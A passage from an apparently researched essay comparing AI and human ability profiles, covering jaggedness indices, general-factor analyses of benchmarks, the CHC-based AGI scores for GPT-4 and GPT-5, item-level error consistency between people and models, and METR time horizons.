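| None | −1, 1, 3 | 1.63 |
| The lead on the third task grows from 3 to 30 | −1, 1, 3 | 1.63 |
| Drop the weakest task | 1, 3 | 1.00 |
| Add a task on which the model scores −3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2.24 |

With clipping, J stays the same when the lead grows tenfold. Without clipping, J would jump to 14.17 and the other two tasks would barely affect it, which is a good reason to clip. But if AI's limits follow a different pattern from human limits, we should expect extreme peaks, and clipping removes some of the evidence for them. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the clipping limit to a meaningful human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, or using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to outliers.

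Adding or dropping one task changes J by about 0.6 in this example, as much as the difference between the two Gemini models. Comparisons over time are therefore only meaningful if the list of tasks stays the same. J also measures how uneven a model's abilities are but doesn't show where it is strong or weak, so it's much more informative alongside the full profile.

### One general ability?

A single number might describe an AI quite well if all its abilities rose and fell together. People's mental abilities roughly follow this pattern. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers have since found the same thing in many populations and cultures.

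Psychologists study the pattern of people's abilities with factor analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations between columns. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

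If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation in scores is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. For ten tests, that share is 46% when r is 0.4 and 91% when r is 0.9. In people, it is usually 40% to 60% (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists call the underlying dimension the general factor.

Across AI models, the general factor often looks even stronger. Krakauer describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because the results resembled acquired knowledge in people and gave little sign of an ability to solve new kinds of problems. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

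Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a more varied set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for a smaller share of the variation, about half, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second component, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics.

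The author couldn't interpret this component until a colleague recognised that it corresponded to Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, so the component may reflect a company's priorities more than any natural division between abilities. The shares are also uncertain, because few models have results for every test and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

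### Why a general factor can mislead

Finding a general factor in both people and AI may not support the common-scale picture, because a sample of AI models is very different from a sample of people. A sample of models usually covers several years, during which companies used more and more computing power and data, and models improved at nearly everything.

An example with six imaginary models, two released each year, shows how much this matters. In 2023, one model scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in coding, and the other scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in coding. The 2024 pair scores 30 points higher than the 2023 pair in both skills, and the 2025 pair scores another 30 points higher. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, but across all six models the correlation between the two skills is 0.92.

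Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. This may partly explain why scores on unrelated benchmarks correlate so strongly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Krakauer gives two more reasons to expect high correlations: models learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies try to improve their results on benchmarks they already know.

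Looking at shorter periods reduces the effect of time. Using four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next few months, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The fall coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and could mean that AI abilities are becoming more specialised. But the last group contains only four models, so few that even unrelated scores could produce a large first component by chance.

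More data would help. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies factor analysis to over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, partly to separate real differences in ability from measurement noise. But a larger sample is not enough by itself to determine why the scores rise together.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on all sorts of tasks, and improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and companies do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

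The author takes Claude's uneven strengths as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to find an unusual task that companies haven't trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily run this test, or answer Cotra's question about transfer between skills, without knowing what was in the training data.

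Even a genuine general factor wouldn't show that a model's profile is flat, because factor analysis compares models with one another, while jaggedness describes how they compare with people. Suppose every model is far above people at chess and far below them at reading a clock, and each new model improves by the same amount at both. The two skills would correlate perfectly across models, but every model would still be extremely jagged.

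The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who develop tests of AI abilities, argues that it's inconsistent to think that models are jagged but have only one to three underlying abilities. The chess example shows that these two claims aren't strictly inconsistent. The team's stronger point is that factor analysis can't find an ability that all the models in a sample have, or that all of them lack, because that ability doesn't explain any differences between them. The analysis would therefore miss a weakness that every current model shares.

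This also helps explain why studies disagree on the number of factors. The ADeLe Team mentions a 2023 study that found three and another that found one, and attributes such conflicts to changing models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Human abilities are much more stable, so psychologists can test the same structure again decades later.

Psychologists don't agree on what causes the general factor in people. Some think it reflects a single underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or that abilities strengthen one another as people grow up. Even if AI showed the same statistical pattern, it could have a different cause.

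### A profile based on human intelligence tests

Researchers can also choose the abilities in advance and measure each one, rather than look for dimensions in the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so an AI that matches such a person on all ten scores 100%.

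| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, such as what a user said the previous day. Factor analysis of these two models would not have revealed that weakness, because both have it.

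Hendrycks and colleagues think such gaps are easy to overlook because models can sometimes work around them. For instance, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing the ten abilities beforehand, so that a system can't pass by doing well on a favourable selection of them. It also finds the definition unclear about whether it's enough for a model to perform well when someone prompts it.

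The scores also stop at the level of an educated adult, which is a bigger weakness for comparing AI's limits with people's. A model that can do school calculus and one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis could both get 10 for mathematics. The profile therefore shows where AI falls short of people but not how far ahead it is elsewhere, and the view that AI has a different pattern of abilities concerns both.

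The total is also controversial. It's an average, so a very high score in one area can make up for complete failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it could be misleading, because an AI could score 90% in total and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He uses a family of averages that give increasing weight to weak scores. The family runs from the ordinary average, through the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), to the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any one score is. Averaging the results across this range lowers GPT-4's total from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, the figure he uses, to 24%.

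That seems closer to how a serious weakness affects real work, but the exact numbers are hard to defend. GPT-5's zero for memory would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth, which gives about 16%. Replacing them with a thousandth would give about twice as much, even though both amount to almost no memory. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a set of difficult puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason for percentages on unrelated scales to agree.

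As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scores are good evidence that a widely used model had very uneven abilities in 2025, but they can't show which of those gaps remain.

### A profile based on what tasks demand

A model's average score on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by rating the questions first. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. A demand of 0 means the question doesn't require the ability, and the top category is "5+".

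People couldn't realistically rate enough questions by hand, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the human consensus.

The researchers then tested 15 language models on these questions. To measure each ability, they used only questions that didn't demand any other ability at a higher level, and plotted how often the model succeeded at each level of demand. A model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reached 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. Adding hundreds of very hard questions would lower its average score but should leave this number nearly unchanged. The number also doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, as a general factor does.

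The ratings showed that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of several other abilities. If a model does badly on such a benchmark, people may attribute its low score to the wrong ability.

The differences between the models' profiles fit how companies had built them. Larger models knew more, while smaller ones trained to imitate them lost some of that knowledge. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and answering questions about what other people think. The result about other people's thoughts is less certain because it rests on only about 300 questions.

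Zhou and colleagues also used the demand ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular question right. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen success got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score across models, weighted toward the stronger ones, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks.

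This gives some support to the common-scale picture, because people wrote the scales and questions with higher demands were generally harder for models too. But a few of the scales don't really measure how hard a question is for people. One measures how unlikely a question, or something like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, which could matter much more to a language model than to a person. Models could also follow the human order of difficulty within each ability while reaching much higher levels on some abilities than on others, as the different-pattern picture predicts.

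To compare an AI's abilities with people's, a researcher has to know what each level means in human terms. Each step up was supposed to cut the share of the world's population who could succeed by a factor of about 10. Romero and colleagues checked this against their estimates for the world's population and found that the steps were very unequal. One step cut the share by a factor of about 5 for knowledge, about 17 for attention and about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. For comprehension, a step made almost no difference.

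Four steps up the knowledge scale would therefore make success about 600 times rarer among people, and four steps up the volume scale about a million times rarer. A model that reaches level 4 on both scales has a very jagged profile relative to people, even though its two scores are equal. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues found that AI was further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities. Their correction relies on the same language-model estimates that did badly on TIMSS, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

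*Nature* published the study by Zhou and colleagues on 1 April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the study concluded that AI can reason, but only up to a point, and that people disagree about whether it can because their tests demand different levels of reasoning. That point has probably moved since. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Some models' estimated abilities were above 5, where the scales no longer distinguish between levels. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, has asked other researchers to help build a new version for stronger models.

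Harder questions and better human data would make these profiles more accurate, but a profile would still be an average over many questions. A person and a model could both have a 50% chance of success at level 4 and fail on completely different questions.

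## Checking whether people and AI fail on the same questions

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 questions right. They should have missed mostly the same questions if AI's limits follow the human pattern, and often different ones if not. Their scores would be equal either way, so researchers compare the results question by question.

### Comparing what people and models find hard

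One method is to check whether people and models find the same questions hard. Researchers give the same questions to a group of people and several models, then calculate the share of each group that got each question wrong. If they have only one model, they can use its failure rate over repeated attempts. They then correlate the two sets of numbers, often by rank. A correlation of 1 means the order of difficulty is the same, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative number means models tend to do better on the questions people find harder.

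Even a model with exactly human difficulties wouldn't reach 1, because a different group of people would put the items in a slightly different order. To find out how much this matters, researchers split the human sample randomly into two halves, calculate each item's difficulty in each half and correlate the results. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this 1,000 times with survey respondents. Since each half has only half the people, the correlation between halves, r, understates how reliable the full sample is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

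reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Even a perfect prediction of human difficulty can be expected to reach a correlation no higher than the square root of the reliability. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75, and the ceiling is √0.75 = 0.87. A correlation of 0.40 between models and people is still low compared with that ceiling, but less so than compared with a ceiling of 1.

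The models' results are usually noisy too. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the general rule that noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.75, a true correlation of 0.40 will look like 0.30.

Some researchers skip these corrections and compare a model directly with the split-half correlation, which can make the model look better than it is. On one measure in the survey study, a model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. The model's predictions had no sampling noise of their own, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the model is more human than people.

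### Counting shared errors

Error consistency compares two solvers directly. It measures how far they fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

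Two solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two solvers at 80%, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, or 68%. If they actually agree on 76% of items, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

| Errors in common, out of 20 each on 100 items | Observed agreement | κ |
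|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4, as expected by chance | 68% | 0 |
| 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains kappa in terms of copying. Two equally accurate solvers would have a kappa of 0.25 if one copied the other's result on a quarter of the items and answered the rest independently.

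Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If one solver gets 95% right and the other 60%, they must disagree on at least 35% of items. Kappa then can't exceed 0.15, even if the weaker solver misses every item the stronger one misses. If one solver makes no errors, kappa is always 0.

### Image recognition

Image-recognition networks had become about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether the networks worked in the same way as people. They used results from an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

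On 1,280 of these mixed pictures, error consistency averaged 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Networks with very different designs failed on many of the same pictures. This may be partly because they had all learned from the same collection of photographs, ImageNet.

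The gap between people and networks is a little smaller than it looks, because people tend to have similar accuracies, which makes a higher kappa possible. But the gap held up fairly well when Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later experiment with 52 networks and 17 kinds of distorted picture, and calculated how much each result could have varied by chance. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the networks. Researchers had also used the differences between networks to rank them by how human they were, but most of those differences were too uncertain to support a ranking.

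Another problem is that some distortions are harder than others. Everyone recognises a slightly blurred dog, but not one so blurred that no useful information is left. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore sorted the pictures from that experiment by how far each distortion lowered human accuracy, and set aside those on which people could only guess. They then divided each model's similarity to people by people's similarity to one another, so a score of 1 would mean that the model was as similar to people as another person is.

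No model came close to 1. Models trained on images and text together were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks, an older design, were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately hard pictures but less human-like on very hard ones, so a ranking at one level of difficulty may not apply at another. Only four people saw each kind of distortion, so the finer distinctions are uncertain.

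One of Xu and colleagues' results suggests more similarity between people and models. They checked whether solvers who were both wrong had given the same wrong answer. On moderately hard pictures, several models came close to the human level of agreement. People and models may be misled by different pictures but often give the same wrong answer when both are misled.

### Exams and physical predictions

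Image networks are a limited guide to language models. Exams offer a more direct comparison because many students have already taken them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models four sets of exam questions in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* and compared the results with how hard the questions were for students. More than 300 students had answered each question on the medical exam.

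| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for models and for students | Questions that at least 90% of models solved | The same, among the third hardest for students | Among the third easiest for students, questions that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0% |
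| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low partly because the models got so many questions right that there was little variation left to correlate, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the medical exam, 24.4% of the questions had a failure rate above 10% among the models. If models and students had found the same questions hard, all of these would be among the hardest third for students, and only about 27% of that third would have had a failure rate of 10% or less. The actual figure was 70.4%, close to the 75.6% for the whole exam, so the questions students found hardest were only slightly harder than average for the models.

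The last column fits the common-scale picture better. Most models almost never failed a question that students found easy, so the mismatch comes mainly from models solving questions that students can't. But exams rarely test things that nearly everyone can do, such as counting objects in a photograph, so they are a poor way to find tasks that are easy for people but that models fail.

Li and colleagues showed each model questions with the answers and asked how hard students would find them. The models' estimates also agreed more with one another than with the students' actual results, with which they correlated at only 0.28 on average. The models seem to share a mistaken idea of what students find hard, but this doesn't establish that they fail on the same questions.

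Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, compared the errors of people and AI models. The task was to watch 1,200 short simulated videos that stop before the outcome and predict whether two objects would touch. About 100 people had judged each video. The researchers trained a small network on top of each of three existing vision models to give the answer. The best model, V-JEPA2, got 73.2% right, compared with 74.2% for people.

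V-JEPA2 and people had nearly equal scores, but the correlation between what the model found hard and what people found hard was 0.38. Human difficulty therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in difficulty for the model. V-JEPA2 was 11.8 percentage points better than people on scenes with linked objects and 10.5 points worse on dominoes, where one event sets off the next.

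To measure shared errors, the researchers divided the number of videos that two solvers both got wrong by the number that at least one of them got wrong. The average overlap was 0.41 between two models and 0.26 between a model and people. If errors were independent, two solvers that each missed 25% to 30% of the videos would have an overlap of about 0.14 to 0.18. Models therefore shared more errors with people than expected by chance, and many more with each other.

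People's majority answer differed from V-JEPA2's on 26.4% of videos, while the majority answers of two random halves of the human sample differed on 4.8%. The human figure is low partly because a vote among fifty people cancels out individual mistakes, so two individuals would disagree much more often. The study is strong evidence that V-JEPA2 differs from people as a group, but it doesn't measure how much more V-JEPA2 differs from a typical person than two people differ from each other.

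### Whole tasks and single questions

People and models look more alike when researchers compare whole tasks. *HUME* (2025) tested both on 19 combinations of a text task and a language. The average scores of people and models had a correlation of 0.52, so models often did well on the tasks where people did well.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared children and models on both whole tasks and single items. It used 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children had done six kinds of task: mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, understanding what other people think, completing visual patterns and rotating shapes mentally. The researchers gave the same items to 22 models that process both images and text, at least ten times each.

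Across the six tasks, difficulty for models correlated positively with difficulty for children, and the correlation was stronger for larger models. Even for the commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, it was significantly lower than the correlation between one half of the children and the other. The gap arose mainly because models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation, where they did little better than guessing.

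Within tasks, most correlations were positive but small. In mathematics, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions, and the hardest items for models required counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, flat shapes were easier for children and three-dimensional ones for models.

Other comparisons of single items have given similarly low or mixed results:

| Study | Items | Correlation between difficulty for models and for people |
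|---|---|---|
| *RIDE* (2025) | 2,000 mathematics problems, 35 models | 0.34 |
| *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) | Intermediate English reading | 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model |
| The same study | Some history questions for 9- and 10-year-olds | Negative |
| *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) | ARC, a set of science questions | Weakly positive |
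| The same study | MMLU-Pro, a harder test of many subjects | Mostly none or negative |

These studies don't all measure human difficulty the same way. *RIDE*, for example, uses a rating scale for competition problems instead of counting how many people failed. Others measure how long people take.

The results for tasks and for items can both be right, because averaging hides differences between items. Suppose an item's difficulty for a model is its difficulty for people plus an unrelated part specific to the model, and that this part has twice the standard deviation of human difficulty. Across items, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model is then 1 / √(1 + 2²) = 0.45. Now suppose each task has 100 items and the model-specific part varies independently between items. Averaging over a task's items divides that part's standard deviation by 10, from 2 to 0.2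 times that of human difficulty. If tasks vary as much in their average difficulty for people as items do, the correlation across tasks is 1 / √(1 + 0.2²) = 0.98.

Real correlations between tasks are far below 0.98, so models must also have trouble with some whole tasks, such as mental rotation, for reasons that don't average out. These correlations are also imprecise, because six tasks, or even 19, are very few for a correlation.

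How well difficulty for people predicts models' errors also depends on the range of difficulty tested. Items within a benchmark are often similarly difficult, so small peculiarities can change their order. With a wide enough range, difficulty for people predicts models' errors well even within a task. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on problems that included sums with up to 100 digits and anagrams of 3 to 20 letters. They used people's expectations to estimate how likely an average person would be to fail each problem. The models' accuracy fell as the estimated chance of human failure rose, and the correlations were high in nearly every case.

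Human difficulty is therefore a reasonable guide to where a model will fail mainly when the differences in difficulty are large. A model is more likely to fail on a 20-letter anagram than on a 3-letter one, as people are, but knowing which questions on a medical exam people find harder is of little help in predicting which ones the model will miss.

### Whether better models fail more like people

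If any learner naturally mastered what people find easy before what people find hard, models should become more like people as they improve. Tan and colleagues' results support this to some extent. Larger models' order of difficulty was closer to people's across tasks and, to a lesser degree, within them. In mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models' answers were most like those of less able children, while larger models' answers were more like those of abler children. Larger models may seem more human across tasks partly because they have stopped guessing, since the scores of a model that guesses at everything depend only on how many answers each question offers.

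*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that older language models, like people, made more logical errors when a problem was abstract or conflicted with their expectations about the world. On a harder logic puzzle, the Wason task, the models' errors were less like people's.

Other evidence suggests that models don't reliably become more humanlike as they improve. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, no more consistent on line drawings or mixed pictures, and less consistent on ordinary photographs. In *HUME*, the correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for the smaller and older GPT-4.1 Mini, although with 19 data points that difference means little.

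In a *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues worried most about easy questions. They tested models from 2020 to 2023 in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open project BLOOM. Newer models could add numbers with more than 50 digits but might still fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The researchers found hardly any range of difficulty in which a user could safely assume that a model would be right, except for easy science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect.

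They also compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The trained versions were right more often, but their errors corresponded less closely to what people find difficult. This agrees with Binz and colleagues' later finding that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting human responses. The trained versions also declined to answer much less often, so they often gave plausible wrong answers where the earlier versions had failed obviously.

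Zhou and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, which might have been expected to check simple answers and get them right. Reasoning has helped but not solved the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that reasoning models still failed at simple counting and logic when the problems became long. The researchers also rewrote well-known puzzles to make the solutions trivial, but the models didn't always do better. Models have become much more reliable on easy questions since GPT-4. By 2026, the best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam rarely failed an elementary prompt in a single try, but they were less reliable over repeated attempts.

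The two sets of findings are compatible. As a model improves, it can do more of the tasks that people can do, so the order of difficulty of tasks for the model may become more like the order for people. Its remaining errors can still be peculiar to it.

### What can distort the comparison

High scores are the most common problem. In Tan and colleagues' study, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item right, so there was no variation in difficulty to correlate with children's. One way around this is to measure how confident a model is as well as whether it is right. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* found that GPT-5 made no errors on a reading task. Llama-2-70b, an older model, was also perfect when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers. But those probabilities showed that it was less sure of the kinds of item on which people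 make more errors, a similarity to people that its score did not show.

Errors in the answer key distort this comparison more as scores rise. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on ten. Two excellent solvers answer those ten correctly and lose the marks. Each also makes ten real mistakes, none of which the other makes. Both score 98%, and kappa is 0.49, which wrongly suggests substantial similarity.

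Guessing usually has the opposite effect. Suppose two solvers know the answers to the same 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guess the rest. Each will score about 80%, but kappa will be only about 0.38. Guessing can also make a model look superhuman. On the videos that most people got wrong, people were right 30.7% of the time and V-JEPA2 was right 50.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by tossing a coin. Asking a model the same question several times, with the answers in a different order each time, helps separate knowledge from luck.

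A model may also have seen some of the items in training. It could then get a hard question right from memory and miss an easy one that it hadn't seen, which would weaken any correlation with human difficulty. The items in *LEVANTE-bench* are public, and Tan and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them. They don't consider this critical because they weren't mainly interested in how high the scores were. That is only partly reassuring, because memorising some of the items would also change which ones a model gets wrong.

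Finally, many studies test too few people. If four people answer an item, its measured difficulty can take only five values, and one careless answer changes it by 25 percentage points. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a 37-question reasoning test, had results from only five people. Its best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the researchers could be 95% confident only that it was at the 86th or higher.

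Measuring error consistency takes a lot of data even when the human sample is large. With 400 items, the range of uncertainty around a kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in image recognition. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per solver and an accuracy of around 75%, with a maximum of 90%. These conditions are becoming difficult to meet for the best language models, because most people would be guessing on questions hard enough to bring a model down to 75%, and the few experts who wouldn't be are unlikely to answer a thousand of them.

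## Checking whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it, and checks whether AI becomes less likely to succeed as that time increases. Counting how many people fail works for exam questions, but competent people can complete many tasks if they have enough time. A programmer might fix one bug in ten minutes and another in two days. Measuring time also covers a much wider range of difficulty than an exam, from a second's work to a week's.

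### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of program from four file names, takes people about three seconds. Another takes about an hour and involves working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program to do it. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

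METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. An AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and see the results, then attempts each task about eight times. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

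METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length t at which its chance of success is 50%. β is the slope. Each time the length of a task doubles, the odds of failure grow by a factor of e^β. A slope of about 0.6 is typical for METR's tasks, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

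A model with a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 100 minutes would have these chances of success:

| Time the task takes people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 35% |
| 400 minutes | 23% |
| 800 minutes | 14% |

A 400-minute task is two doublings above the horizon, so the odds of failure are e^(0.6 × 2) = 3.32 to 1, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 3.32) = 23%. For an 80% chance of success, the odds have to be 4 to 1 in the model's favour, so the task has to be ln(4) / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings below the horizon, or about a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

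On the same curve, the model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take people half a minute or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. But the example shows why a 100-minute horizon doesn't mean people can safely give the model tasks that would take them 100 minutes.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends on them. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR also doesn't treat repetitive work as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people could solve them in parallel.

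The 50% horizon on Kwa and colleagues' tasks was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### What a good fit shows

In that study, the time a task took people, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded at it, a correlation of about −0.9. By comparison, the correlations between exam difficulty for people and for models were mostly below 0.4. Within METR's set of tasks, then, AI's order of difficulty is much like the human order. This is some of the best evidence for the common-scale picture.

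Kwa and colleagues averaged success over models from GPT-2 to o3, and their longest task takes people about 100,000 times as long as their shortest. The match between human time and AI success would probably look less close for a single model on a narrower set of tasks. Fithian also found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so AI got from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

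Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. If it had had an even chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only one task in 64. So a 50% horizon mostly describes a mixture of tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and something other than the time they take people must explain the difference.

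How hard a task is for AI also seems to depend partly on what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 messiness features, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on messier ones, but they improved at similar rates on messier and less messy tasks.

The fit also doesn't show that length itself causes failure, because longer tasks tend to need more knowledge and planning as well. If every step is another chance to go wrong, the success rate should follow a somewhat different curve from the one METR fitted. METR also chose tasks that are self-contained, precisely described and easy for a program to score, so a good fit on them doesn't guarantee a good fit on other tasks.

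### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR applied a version of the method to existing benchmarks from several fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives a picture of the models of that time:

| Field | 50% horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
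| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
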